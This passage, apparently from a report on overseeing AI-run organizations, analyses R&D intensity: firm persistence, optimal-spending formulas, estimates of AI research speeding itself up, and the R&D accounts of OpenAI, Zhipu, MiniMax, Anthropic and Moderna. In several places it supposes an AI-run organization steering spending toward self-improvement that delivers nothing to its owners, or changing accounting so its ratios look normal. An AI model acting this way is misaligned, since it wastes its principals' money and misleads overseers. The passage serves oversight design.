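Between a fifth and a quarter of the firms in such an industry would spend more than twice the median. If an overseer investigated every firm that passed 30%, most of the investigations would concern firms with nothing wrong. A threshold that only one firm in twenty exceeds would have to be between 56% and 78%, and an organization could triple its research share from the median without crossing it.

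The simple average in the last column is well above the median because a few very high ratios pull it up. Published industry ratios instead divide the industry's total R&D by its total sales, so they mostly reflect large companies, and small companies with high ratios barely affect them. Before deciding that an organization spends more than its industry, an overseer should check which of these figures is being used for the industry.

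### How long firms keep their positions

A firm's R&D intensity tends strongly to stay near its own past level, which is called persistence, so a firm far from its industry's average will probably stay far from it. In Coad's data, about a sixth of the variation comes from firms changing over time, and the rest comes from lasting differences between firms. A typical firm differed from its own average by about 5 percentage points, while the firms' averages differed from one another by about 16 points.

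Economists had some reason to expect the differences between firms in an industry to shrink. The payoff from research is hard to predict, so a firm might copy its competitors, and investors who compare those firms might push them toward the same ratio. Coad tested for this convergence in two ways.

He first found that firms below their industry's average tend to catch up, but slowly. In his simplest calculation, a firm 5 points below the average raised its ratio about 4% faster over the next year than a firm at the average, enough to take it from 5.0% to 5.2% of sales. The size of the gap explained less than 4% of the variation in how firms' ratios changed from year to year.

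He then found that the spread within industries widened between 2000 and 2015. Among the 535 firms present in both years, the standard deviation of the gap between a firm and its industry's average grew from 4.9 to 5.7 percentage points. The spread can widen even as firms with low ratios drift upward, because a research breakthrough or a bad year for sales opens new gaps at other firms.

Among the 10 largest companies in each of four sectors, R&D ratios moved apart in industrial machinery, came slightly closer together in software, and stayed far apart in drugs and semiconductors. Coad concludes that well-known rivals do not closely imitate one another's research budgets.

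A company's ratio may stay high for years because one year's research leads to the next, since the laboratories have staff and the trials are under way. It may also stay high because the company has some lasting feature, such as a strategy or an unusually able research team, that would raise its spending whatever it had done the year before. Pigini, Sterlacchini and Valentini (2025), in *Persistence of R&D intensities in the world's top investors in R&D*, separated these explanations statistically for large research spenders in drugs, software, technology hardware and electronics. They found that companies steer more toward their own target than toward their sector's average.

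In the most research-intensive sectors, the companies with steadily high ratios tend to be younger and less profitable. They spend a larger share of sales on R&D for several years to catch up with older competitors. An earlier version of the research, *Persistence of R&D Intensities in the World's Top Investors in R&D* (Pigini, Sterlacchini and Valentini, 2023), found that companies starting with low ratios were more likely to move toward the middle than those starting with high ratios. Outside the drug industry, larger companies were less likely to stay in the top fifth.

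The first large AI-run organizations will probably be young, and many may have low profits. This evidence suggests that it would be normal for similar human-run companies to have R&D intensity near the top of their industry for several years. A sudden change in an organization's own ratio would be rarer than a large gap between its ratio and its industry's, although Intel's and Nvidia's ratios both changed suddenly for ordinary commercial reasons.

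### Why companies smooth their research spending

Many managers set research budgets by a rule of thumb. Coad quotes Ralph Gomory, a former IBM executive, as saying that R&D is "often a fixed percent of sales" and that 10% is reasonable for a high-tech company. If companies followed such a rule every year, their ratios would stay constant and their research budgets would rise and fall with sales. Intel did nearly the opposite between 2021 and 2023, as did US companies in general in 2001.

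The two observations fit together if a company has a target ratio but approaches it slowly. A simple version is

R&D this year = R&D last year + a × (target ratio × sales this year − R&D last year),

where *a* is the fraction of the gap that the company closes in a year. Suppose its target is 15%, and its sales fall from $1,000 million to $800 million and stay there. The table compares a company that closes 30% of the gap each year with one that closes all of it at once.

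| | R&D, slow adjustment ($ million) | Ratio | R&D, immediate adjustment ($ million) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fall | 150 | 15.0% | 150 | 15.0% |
| First year after | 141 | 17.6% | 120 | 15.0% |
| Second year | 135 | 16.8% | 120 | 15.0% |
| Third year | 130 | 16.3% | 120 | 15.0% |

The slow company keeps its research budget steadier, which economists call smoothing, but its ratio varies more. The usual explanation for smoothing is that research depends on people. Researchers who lose their jobs take their knowledge with them, sometimes to a competitor. Their replacements take months to hire and longer to become useful, and a half-finished drug trial is worth little. A company that expects sales to recover may therefore find it cheaper to keep paying its researchers through a slump.

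Salaries and benefits made up 55% of R&D costs among very small US businesses, according to the business magazine Site Selection. The share was 80% in the information sector and 39% in manufacturing, where research needs more equipment and materials. Larger companies may divide their costs differently.

An AI-run organization might instead spend most of its research budget on rented computing power, which would remove much of the reason for smoothing. When the rental ends, the code, experimental results and trained models remain in storage. The organization can stop a training run, save a copy and resume months later. It has nobody to rehire, so it could behave like the company that adjusts at once, keeping its ratio steady while its research budget changes sharply.

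R&D spending could grow just as suddenly. Nvidia's 39% increase in one year is fast for a company that has to recruit engineers, but an AI-run organization could add that much computing power in weeks if a supplier had it available. The record of human-run companies therefore probably understates how quickly an AI-run organization, whether well or badly behaved, might change its spending.

Renting computing power can be a fixed cost, depending on the terms. Cloud companies often give large customers lower prices in return for multiyear commitments, and the customer then owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. An organization that buys its chips has a similar fixed cost, because depreciation continues when the chips are idle. During a shortage, an organization might also keep computing power it doesn't need for fear of not getting it back, much as a company holds on to researchers.

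Computing power also differs from staff in that the same machine can switch between serving customers and training a new model. Suppose an AI-run organization has revenue of $400 million and a fixed computing contract worth $100 million a year. It uses $70 million of the computing power to serve customers and $30 million for research, its only research cost, so its R&D intensity is 7.5%. If demand falls by a fifth, revenue drops to $320 million and serving customers takes $56 million of computing power. If the organization then uses the idle $14 million for research, its R&D intensity rises to 13.8%, although its total computing bill has not changed. The extra research costs its owners nothing unless they could have rented the idle machines to someone else.

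## What determines how much a firm should spend on research?

A firm should increase its R&D spending until another dollar would add less than a dollar of profit before research costs. Economists can turn this condition into a formula for the most profitable R&D intensity, but the inputs differ so much between firms that 16% can be right for one and 65% for another.

### The rule for a single year

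Dorfman and Steiner derived the rule for advertising in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954), and later economists applied the same reasoning to research. The rule uses two quantities. The margin, m, is the share of each extra dollar of sales left after the firm pays to make and deliver the product, but before it pays for research. The elasticity, e, is the percentage by which sales rise when the firm increases its R&D spending by 1%.

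1. The firm's profit is m × sales − R&D.
2. One more dollar of R&D costs a dollar and earns m times the sales it adds. Profit peaks when the two are equal, so the last dollar of R&D must add 1/m dollars of sales.
3. By the definition of e, the last dollar of R&D adds e × sales / R&D dollars of sales.
4. Setting these two amounts equal gives

R&D / sales = m × e.

Suppose a firm has sales of $1,000 million, a margin of 0.6 and an elasticity of 0.2. Its most profitable research budget is 12% of sales, or $120 million. Raising that budget by 1% would cost $1.2 million and add 0.2% to sales, or $2 million. The firm would keep $1.2 million of those added sales, which equals the extra cost, so it would gain nothing from a larger or smaller budget.

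Margins alone can justify large differences in research spending between industries. Another copy of a program costs a software publisher almost nothing to produce, so its margin may be 0.9, while a contract manufacturer's may be 0.1. If the elasticity of sales with respect to research were the same at both, the publisher should spend nine times as large a share of its sales on research. The elasticity is much harder to observe than the margin, because nobody sees what a firm would have sold with a different research budget. An elasticity of 0.2 means that doubling R&D would raise sales by about 15%.

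The formula does not include the firm's size, which fits the finding by Cohen and colleagues that size hardly matters. *A simple model of R&D* (Lee, 2002) extends the Dorfman–Steiner rule so that the best ratio depends on how strongly customers respond to price and quality and on how productive the firm's own research is. Two rivals selling to the same customers can therefore have different best ratios.

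### When knowledge lasts for years

The static rule assumes that research pays off at once and loses its value at the end of the year. But a drug patent may earn money for a decade, and a chip design for two or three years. A more realistic version treats past research as a stock of knowledge that grows with R&D spending and shrinks as knowledge becomes obsolete. It needs three more quantities: the yearly rate at which knowledge loses its value (d), the yearly return the owners could earn elsewhere (r), and the growth rate of sales (g).

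Holding one dollar of knowledge for a year costs r + d, since the owners give up the return they could have had and the knowledge loses part of its value. If e now measures how sales respond to the stock of knowledge, the last dollar of it earns m·e × sales / stock a year. The firm should build up knowledge until the two are equal:

stock / sales = m·e / (r + d).

R&D then has to replace the knowledge that decays and enlarge the stock as fast as sales grow, so R&D = (g + d) × stock. Combining the two gives

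R&D / sales = m·e·(g + d) / (r + d).

If sales grow at the rate of return that owners require, the formula reduces to the static rule. A firm growing more slowly than that should spend less than m·e, and a firm growing faster should spend more, because it has to build up knowledge for a business that will soon be larger. The table applies the formula to two invented firms.

| | Mature firm | Fast-growing firm |
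|---|---|---|
| Margin (m) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Elasticity (e) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Growth of sales (g) | 0.05 | 1.2 |
| Decay of knowledge (d) | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| Required return (r) | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Best stock of knowledge, relative to sales | 80% | 38% |
| Best R&D intensity | 16% | 65% |

The growth rates compound continuously, so a rate of 1.2 multiplies sales by about 3.3 each year. Growth accounts for most of the difference between the two firms. If the second firm grew as slowly as the first, its best ratio would be 21%.

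No firm could keep up such growth for long. A firm that started with revenue of $10 billion would pass $4 trillion after five years and exceed the output of the world economy after eight. The formula can still apply during a short burst of growth, because it compares the year's return on knowledge with the cost of holding it that year. Once sales stopped growing, the best ratio would drop to 19%, and a firm that kept spending 65% would be wasting its owners' money.

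The formula also assumes that research becomes useful immediately, that twice the budget buys twice the knowledge, and that the firm can adjust its stock of knowledge freely. Research takes time, and a laboratory that triples its budget in a year will duplicate some work. Even if every assumption held, the answer would still depend on an accurate estimate of e. If the fast-growing firm's elasticity were 0.3, its best ratio would be 39%, and if it were 0.7, the best ratio would be 92%. An overseer who did not know which elasticity was right could not say whether a ratio of 65% was far too high or far too low.

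### Demand, opportunity and the ability to keep the gains

Economists have long disagreed about which of these inputs matters most. *An Exploration into the Determinants of Research Intensity* (Pakes and Schankerman, 1984) sets out three explanations and tests them together. The first is demand. A discovery costs little to reuse, so it is worth more to a firm that expects to sell more units. The second is technological opportunity, which is how easily a firm can use existing science to turn research into better or cheaper products. The third is appropriability, a firm's ability to keep the gains from its discoveries instead of losing them to imitators. In the formula, demand enters mainly through g and opportunity through e. Appropriability affects both e and m, because a discovery that rivals copy brings in fewer sales and forces prices down.

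Pakes and Schankerman's first data set covered 433 large US manufacturers in 1963, in four broad industries. To separate real differences from errors, they looked at spending on researchers and on other research inputs. Anything that makes knowledge more valuable to a firm should raise both, while a mistake in reporting one should not. On average, errors of measurement or decision accounted for 28% of the variation in research intensity within an industry. Differences in growth explained only 3% to 6% of the rest. Nearly everything else came from a trait of the firm that hardly changed from year to year. Pakes and Schankerman interpret this trait as appropriability but acknowledge that it may also include opportunity.

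Growth seemed to matter far more for differences in research intensity between industries. In a second data set, of 536 firms in 1976, industries' past growth explained about 65% of the differences in their average research intensity. An industry's growth had about ten times as much effect on a firm's research intensity as the firm's own growth did. Growing industries apparently have something in common, perhaps richer technological opportunities, that leads all their firms to do more research. Causation may also run in the other direction, since successful research makes an industry grow.

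Firms seem to respond to their own growth less than the formula implies. If the mature firm in the table grew by 15% a year instead of 5%, its best ratio would rise by half, from 16% to 24%. Firms that grew 10 percentage points faster had a research intensity about 40% higher in the 1963 data, but only about 11% higher in the 1976 data. Past growth is an imperfect guide to the growth managers expect, but Pakes and Schankerman found much the same result with other measures.

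Appropriability also depends on what rivals do. Levin and Reiss (1984), in *Tests of a Schumpeterian Model of R&D and Market Structure*, model an industry of n identical firms whose research lowers production costs. Without advertising, their condition is

R / (1 − R) = α + γ·θ / n,

where R is R&D intensity. The first term, α, measures technological opportunity: the percentage by which a firm's unit cost falls when it does 1% more research itself. The second, γ, is the percentage by which its unit cost falls when the whole industry does 1% more. The last, θ, is how much the firm expects the industry's total research to rise when it adds a dollar of its own.

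For five firms with α = 0.08 and γ = 0.10, R depends on how each firm expects its rivals to respond when it spends more on research. If each expects its rivals to keep their budgets unchanged, θ is 1 and R is 9.1%. If each expects its rivals together to cut a dollar for every dollar it adds, because they can copy the results for free, θ is 0 and R falls to 7.4%. If each expects every rival to match its increases, θ is 5 and R rises to 15.3%. The technology and the owners' wishes are the same in all three cases. The model leaves out new products, which account for much of the research in most industries, and it ignores uncertainty.

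An overseer of an AI-run organization therefore could not work out the right ratio from growth and industry alone. The overseer would also need to know how much that particular organization gains from research. The AI systems that would receive the money may be the best-informed source, so the overseer would have reason to check their estimate independently, for example by comparing earlier forecasts of extra sales with the sales that research later produced.

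### Why a rule of thumb can survive

Many firms appear to skip these calculations and follow a fixed-percentage rule like the one Ralph Gomory described, though the evidence is mostly indirect. Such a habit would produce the stable firm-level trait that Pakes and Schankerman found, but so would a lasting advantage in keeping the gains from research.

A fixed percentage need not be a bad policy. If the margin m and the elasticity e stay constant, the static rule also gives a fixed percentage. Missing the best ratio also costs little, as in the earlier example of a firm with a margin of 0.6 and an elasticity of 0.2.

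| R&D ($ million) | Sales ($ million) | R&D intensity | Profit after R&D ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 871 | 6.9% | 462 |
| 120 | 1,000 | 12.0% | 480 |
| 180 | 1,084 | 16.6% | 471 |
| 240 | 1,149 | 20.9% | 449 |

Spending 50% more on research than the most profitable amount lowers profit by only 2%, and spending twice that amount lowers it by 6%. Ordinary swings in demand could easily hide losses of that size. Competition therefore puts little pressure on a firm to correct a poor rule of thumb, and profits alone would be a weak check on human or AI managers who preferred somewhat more research than was good for the owners.

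A rule of thumb for research spending is most harmful when the value of research changes quickly. A company that settled on spending 10% of revenue when people did all its research has no particular reason to keep that figure once AI systems do most of it.

### When AI systems do the research

If AI makes each unit of research cheaper, a firm will want more of it, but whether research takes a larger share of the firm's spending depends on how easily it can replace other inputs, such as factories or sales staff. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research becomes 1% cheaper relative to other inputs, a firm that minimizes its costs uses about σ% more research relative to them. The table shows an invented firm that starts with research at 20% of its costs.

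| σ | Research share after its price halves | Research share after its price falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 7% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 33% | 71% |

An airliner manufacturer probably has a low σ, because it must still build every plane no matter how cheap design work becomes. A software company might have a higher σ if a better product means it needs fewer salespeople and support staff. The same fall in the price of research could therefore push two honest firms' ratios in opposite directions.

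AI can supply ideas and code cheaply, but AI developers also need computing power to test them. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined how computing power per employee changed at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They used this to estimate σ, which measures how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other. In their basic model, σ is 2.58, so more researchers can easily make up for less computing power. In a second model, which assumes that experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems, σ is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without more computing power.

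These results rest on 27 yearly observations and a strong assumption about research computing. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for it at most firms, so they set it at a third of training computing for every firm in every year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs made up only 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 and experiments the other 90%. The two figures may reflect different definitions of research, but the gap is wide enough to leave the value of σ unsettled.

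Cunningham and colleagues describe another way to learn what limits research, using the share of research spending that goes to each input. If a firm minimizes its costs, an input's share indicates how much research output would rise if the firm used more of that input. For example, if experiments take 60% of the research budget, 1% more computing power for experiments should raise research output by 0.6%. If the firm does not minimize costs, the shares still indicate what it believes about its inputs. In an AI-run organization, they would indicate what the AI systems believe or prefer.

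AI research can also make later research cheaper, which raises its return. Suppose each dollar of knowledge saves b dollars a year on later research. Holding that dollar then costs only r + d − b, and maintaining and enlarging the stock also takes less new spending. The formula becomes

R&D / sales = m·e·(g + d − b) / (r + d − b).

With b = 0.05, the mature firm should hold a quarter more knowledge relative to its sales, but its best R&D intensity falls from 16% to 15% because the knowledge is cheaper to maintain. The fast-growing firm's best R&D intensity rises from 65% to 69%. If b reached r + d, savings on research alone would cover the cost of holding knowledge, and the formula would no longer give a finite answer.

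Savings on later research count only if that research is worth doing. An AI-run organization could justify spending on self-improvement this year on the grounds that it will make self-improvement cheaper next year, and repeat the argument every year without delivering anything to its principals.

### How strongly does AI research speed itself up?

Economists have not measured b, but they have estimated a related quantity, the returns to research effort. This is roughly how many times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI systems did all the research, more efficient software would let the same computers run more AI researchers. With no new computers or people, progress would then speed up if returns were above 1 and slow down if they were below 1.

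*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research in three subfields of AI, taken from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill. The 90% intervals for two of the three extend below 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that, if the central estimates held and no other obstacle arose, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Their calculation implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Whitfill and Wu rule this out on the grounds that researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. Without that feature, the same returns would give a period of about two years.

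Cunningham and colleagues estimate returns of about 1, because both the efficiency of AI software and the inputs to research had been roughly tripling each year. They also estimate that, before full automation, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one score, made research at least 15% more productive. The score rose by 16 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them about four times as productive. That works out to 9% a point, which is below the threshold, and their estimate was probably generous. But the effect was growing, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are likely approaching the threshold.

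A single figure for returns may hide a bottleneck. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that no number of beginners could match one outstanding researcher, so running more copies of an AI system differs from having a more capable one. He estimates returns of 1.07 for efficiency, which allows more copies, and 3.45 for capability, which lets AI take over more kinds of task. Progress accelerates by itself only if both exceed 1, which happened in 49% of his simulations. His model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so the shortage in Whitfill and Wu's second model could still prevent this acceleration.

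All these estimates draw on years when developers were adding computing power quickly. Some of the progress credited to research may have come from this extra computing power, which would make the returns to research look too high. Chan and colleagues also note that most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which biases the returns downward. Many estimates also rely on rough counts of researchers, such as the number of people publishing papers in a field.

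A firm could not work out how much to spend from even a reliable estimate above 1, because the returns measure the speed of progress and not the firm's profit from it. Rivals might copy the improvements and reduce the inventor's margin, or customers might have little use for them. Cunningham and colleagues consider a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving AI algorithms while its ability to do other valuable work grows much more slowly. In that case, an AI-run drug company could improve its own AI faster every year without discovering medicines any faster.

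## What do today's AI developers spend on research and development?

OpenAI spent $1.47 on research and development for every dollar of revenue in 2025, down from $2.11 in 2024. Two smaller Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, spent more than $3 per dollar of revenue in 2025. At all three companies, human managers and their investors chose how much to spend.

OpenAI does not publish its accounts. Zitron writes in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* that the Financial Times independently verified the audited documents behind the figures below. Garfinkle (2026), in *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business*, was still reluctant to judge leaked accounts she had not seen, and expected the final version to become public with a stock market listing.

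Zhipu, now called Z.AI, is listed in Hong Kong and reports twice a year. Its annual figures come from the *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, which it published under its earlier English name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. Its unaudited figures for the latest half-year come from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*. MiniMax is also listed in Hong Kong. The figures for the three large American companies come from their annual reports.

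| Developer | Period | R&D | Revenue | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $7.81 billion | $3.7 billion | 211% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | $19.18 billion | $13.07 billion | 147% |
| Zhipu | 2024 | RMB 2,195 million | RMB 312 million | 703% |
| Zhipu | 2025 | RMB 3,180 million | RMB 724 million | 439% |
| Zhipu | First half of 2026 | RMB 2,131 million | RMB 954 million | 223% |
| MiniMax | 2024 | $189 million | $30.5 million | about 620% |
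| MiniMax | 2025 | $253 million | $79 million | about 320% |
| Alphabet | 2025 | $61 billion | $403 billion | 15% |
| Meta | 2025 | $57 billion | $201 billion | 29% |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | $32.5 billion | $281.7 billion | 12% |

OpenAI's ratio of 147% is the lowest of the three specialized developers, but it is still more than five times the average for US chip companies, which is the highest average in the US business survey. It is also more than twice the 65% that the growth formula gave for a hypothetical firm whose sales grew about as fast.

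### Research budgets grew while the ratios fell

OpenAI's R&D spending grew to about 2.5 times its 2024 level in 2025, but revenue grew to 3.5 times, so the ratio of R&D to revenue fell by almost a third. R&D still grew more in dollars, by $11.4 billion compared with $9.4 billion for revenue. As a result, R&D exceeded revenue by $6.1 billion in 2025, up from $4.1 billion in 2024.

The ratio of research spending to revenue falls whenever a company adds less research spending per new dollar of revenue than its existing ratio. OpenAI added $1.21 of research spending for each new dollar of revenue, compared with the $2.11 per dollar it had been spending before, so its ratio fell even though research spending rose by more dollars than revenue did. A drug company that starts at 17.8% must add less than 17.8 cents of research spending per new dollar of sales to lower its ratio. A falling ratio is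 therefore evidence of restraint at the drug company, but only weak evidence of restraint at an AI developer that starts above 200%.

Zhipu's half-year figures show the separate effects of revenue and research more clearly. The figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

| | R&D (RMB million) | Revenue (RMB million) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
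| First half of 2025 | 1,595 | 191 | 835% |
| Second half of 2025 | 1,586 | 533 | 297% |
| First half of 2026 | 2,131 | 954 | 223% |

Zhipu's ratio of research spending to revenue fell by almost two-thirds from the first half of 2025 to the second, although its research budget hardly changed. In the first half of 2026, the budget grew by 34% and the ratio fell again.

Prices also affect R&D intensity, because they change the revenue that R&D spending is divided by. Zhipu reports that the average price of using its models through its API roughly doubled after the start of 2026, while use grew more than fortyfold. If a developer doubled all its prices and kept its customers, its R&D intensity would halve with no change in its R&D spending.

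An AI-run organization in OpenAI's position could more than double its spending on self-improvement in a year while its R&D intensity fell toward the normal range. Nvidia's R&D intensity also fell as its research budget grew, but an AI developer spends most of its research budget on making AI systems more capable.

Much of that money buys computing power. OpenAI recorded $10.59 billion of its 2025 payments to Microsoft as research and development, 55% of its R&D total. Zitron thinks this money most likely went to training models. If so, computing made up at least 55% of OpenAI's R&D spending, and more if the company also rented research computing from other suppliers.

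Zhipu also spends most of its R&D budget on things other than pay. Its 981 permanent employees cost RMB 482 million in the first half of 2026, including share-based pay. Even if all of them had worked on research, their pay would have made up only 23% of the R&D budget, down from 31% a year earlier by the same calculation. Total pay fell slightly over that year while R&D spending grew by RMB 537 million, so none of the increase went to pay, and presumably much of it went to computing.

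Zhipu also publishes a "compute multiplier", which is revenue from its programming interface divided by spending on computing power for training and serving customers. The multiplier rose about 14-fold in a year. Because that revenue rose 28-fold, spending on computing must have roughly doubled. The multiplier measures efficiency, as the company says, but anyone who wants to know whether an AI developer is using more computing power has to infer it from the multiplier and revenue growth.

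### AI research inside Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet, Google's parent company, develops the Gemini models but earns most of its money from advertising. The 15% of revenue it spends on research and development therefore covers AI, search, video, phones, cloud services and self-driving cars, and that revenue comes in large part from products more than a decade old. Its ratio of AI research spending to AI revenue could be as high as OpenAI's, but this can't be determined from the company-wide figure.

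If Alphabet added a research program as large as OpenAI's entire 2025 R&D budget, its ratio of R&D to revenue would rise by less than 5 percentage points, from about 15% to about 20%, which is still fairly ordinary for a technology company. Meta's ratio is higher, at 29%, but its R&D also covers virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses, so the higher ratio does not show that Meta puts more into AI.

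These companies own much of their computing power. Alphabet's capital expenditures in 2025 were about $91 billion, one and a half times its R&D expense, and went mostly to servers and data centers. Alphabet buys machines that OpenAI would mostly rent, so the cost of research computing shows up later in Alphabet's R&D figure than in OpenAI's.

For an AI-run organization with a large older business, company-wide R&D intensity would be nearly useless as a measure of self-improvement. An AI-run bank could spend billions improving its own AI and still be below the average for software publishers. The overseer would need separate accounts for the AI systems, including the machines the bank bought for them.

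### Anthropic's bill for computing power

Anthropic filed an S-1 prospectus with US regulators in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. News reports of the filing give a single expense line for compute and infrastructure. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private technology companies, this line includes spending beyond serving customers' requests. It therefore covers at least both serving customers and developing new models, and it leaves out researchers' pay, so it is not comparable with OpenAI's R&D spending.

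Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on research and development in 2025, on revenue of $4.585 billion. According to Sacra, it spent $18.808 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.381 billion in the same period a year earlier. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.242 billion. The quarterly figures below use revenue from Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Where no direct figure is available, they are calculated by subtracting earlier periods from later ones.

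| | Revenue ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure ($ billion) | Compute and infrastructure as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nine months of 2025 | 2.5 | 4.4 | 172% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 144% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 72% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | 58% |

Anthropic divides its revenue by its computing costs and calls the result compute efficiency, so a higher figure means that computing takes a smaller share of revenue. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, rightly treats the ratio's rise to 2.08 in the second quarter as good news for investors. The company's use of computing power was also growing very fast over that period. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that OpenAI's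 spending on computing has tripled each year while Anthropic's has quadrupled. By that estimate, Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The total for Anthropic's line does not show how much of it is research. If research took 30% of it in the first nine months of 2026, research computing would equal 17% of revenue, about the same share as a drug company's R&D. If research took 70%, it would equal 40%. Of the $17.2 billion OpenAI paid Microsoft in 2025, 62% was for R&D and 35% was for the cost of revenue, which is mostly the cost of serving customers. Applying the 62% to Anthropic would put its research computing at 35% of revenue, before any salaries. But OpenAI serves a huge number of people who pay nothing, and the two companies may classify costs differently, so this estimate is a guess and should not go into a table beside OpenAI's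 147%.

US accounting rules require companies to disclose the total R&D costs they expensed in each period, either on the income statement or in the notes. R&D intensity should be calculated by dividing that total, not the computing bill, by revenue.

The third quarter of 2026 also shows how prices can affect such a ratio. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on computing, up from 48% in the previous quarter. Its prospectus attributes the quarter's operating loss primarily to $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. The short-term computing cost significantly more than the same capacity would have cost under the company's multiyear contracts. If it cost 50% more, the quarter's computing would have cost about $8.2 billion at the multiyear price, or 48% of revenue, the same share as in the previous quarter. The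 actual price difference may be larger or smaller, and an overseer would need to know it before concluding from the 10-point rise that the company had begun to use more computing power per dollar of sales.

Anthropic has already committed much of its future spending by contract. Rijo reports that its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. That equals 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, though the contracts run for up to about two decades and the company expects to grow. Tully added up seven computing contracts described in the original filing, totaling $630 billion, and reports that 70% of that value was non-cancellable. If sales fell short, Anthropic would still owe the money, and its computing bill would take a growing share of revenue until the contracts ended.

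Tully also reports that Anthropic has started to buy chips for some data centers instead of renting everything. Its capital expenditures in the first half of 2026 were only $482 million, so it expensed nearly all its computing costs immediately. Chips and related equipment make up about 80% of a data center's cost. As Anthropic buys more of them, comparing its computing expense before and after the change will understate the growth in its spending on computing.

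The companies' losses are an even poorer guide to research spending, because they include large accounting charges that did not pay for any research. Anthropic lost about $80 billion under US accounting rules in the first half of 2026, but had an operating profit of $1.62 billion after adjusting for share-based pay and some other items. Most of the loss came from an increase in the value of notes that investors could convert into shares. OpenAI's 2025 loss includes $41.55 billion from changes in the value of investors' convertible interests and warrants.

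### Gross and net revenue

Developers sell some of their models through cloud platforms run by Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The platform keeps part of what the customer pays and passes the rest to the developer. A developer that reports these sales gross counts the customer's full payment as revenue and the platform's share as an expense, while one that reports them net counts only the amount it receives as revenue. Accounting rules base the choice on which company controls the service before the customer gets it. The developer's profit is the same under either method.

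An invented developer spends $700 million on R&D. It sells $600 million of services directly, and cloud customers pay another $400 million, of which the platforms keep a quarter. On a gross basis its revenue is $1,000 million and its R&D intensity is 70%. On a net basis its revenue is $900 million and its intensity is 78%. If all its customers came through the platforms, the net figure would be 93%. In general,

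net ratio = gross ratio / (1 − c × k),

where *c* is the share of customers' payments that goes through the platforms and *k* is the part of those payments that the platforms keep.

According to City AM's *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*, Anthropic is understood to report some cloud sales gross, while OpenAI reports certain cloud sales net. Other things equal, this makes any ratio to revenue look lower at Anthropic, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Zitron reports $303 million in payments from Microsoft to OpenAI in 2025 but does not explain them. If they were OpenAI's 20% share of Microsoft's sales to its own customers, those customers paid about $1.5 billion. Counting that amount in full would raise OpenAI's revenue to $14.3 billion and lower its R&D intensity from 147% to 134%.

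That would be a modest correction for OpenAI, whose ratio would stay far above any industry average, but it could matter more for an organization near a limit. If an AI-run company renegotiated its cloud contracts so that it could report sales gross, its R&D intensity would fall even if its research spending stayed the same. The company might have sound commercial reasons for the new contracts.

### Biotechnology companies with little or no revenue

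On R&D intensity alone, OpenAI, Zhipu and MiniMax resemble young biotechnology companies much more than software publishers. A young biotechnology company may work for ten years before it has a drug to sell. Its R&D intensity is undefined if it has no revenue, and can go from 1,000% one year to 300% the next if it earns a little from a research partnership. Investors accept this because they are paying for a chance at a valuable drug.

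Research and development intensity at Moderna, the American company that developed one of the main COVID-19 vaccines, has varied across most of the possible range. Its annual reports give these figures.

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | R&D ($ million) | R&D intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 | 496 | about 820% |
| 2020 | 803 | 1,370 | 171% |
| 2021 | 18,471 | 1,991 | 11% |
| 2022 | 19,263 | 3,295 | 17% |
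| 2023 | 6,848 | 4,845 | 71% |
| 2024 | 3,236 | 4,543 | 140% |

In 2021 Moderna's ratio of R&D spending to revenue was below the average for US drug companies because vaccine sales grew faster than the company could expand its laboratories. By 2024 demand for the vaccine had collapsed and the ratio was back near its 2020 level, although the research budget was more than three times as large as in 2020.

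Many biotechnology companies match OpenAI's R&D intensity of 147%, but few of them are as large. Moderna's was close to 10% when its revenue passed $13 billion. A successful drug can earn money for years under patent with little further research, so a biotechnology company's ratio usually drops once it has a product. An AI model faces better competitors within months, so its developer has to keep training new models to hold its customers. That would justify a high ratio for longer, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to tell when the spending should have fallen.

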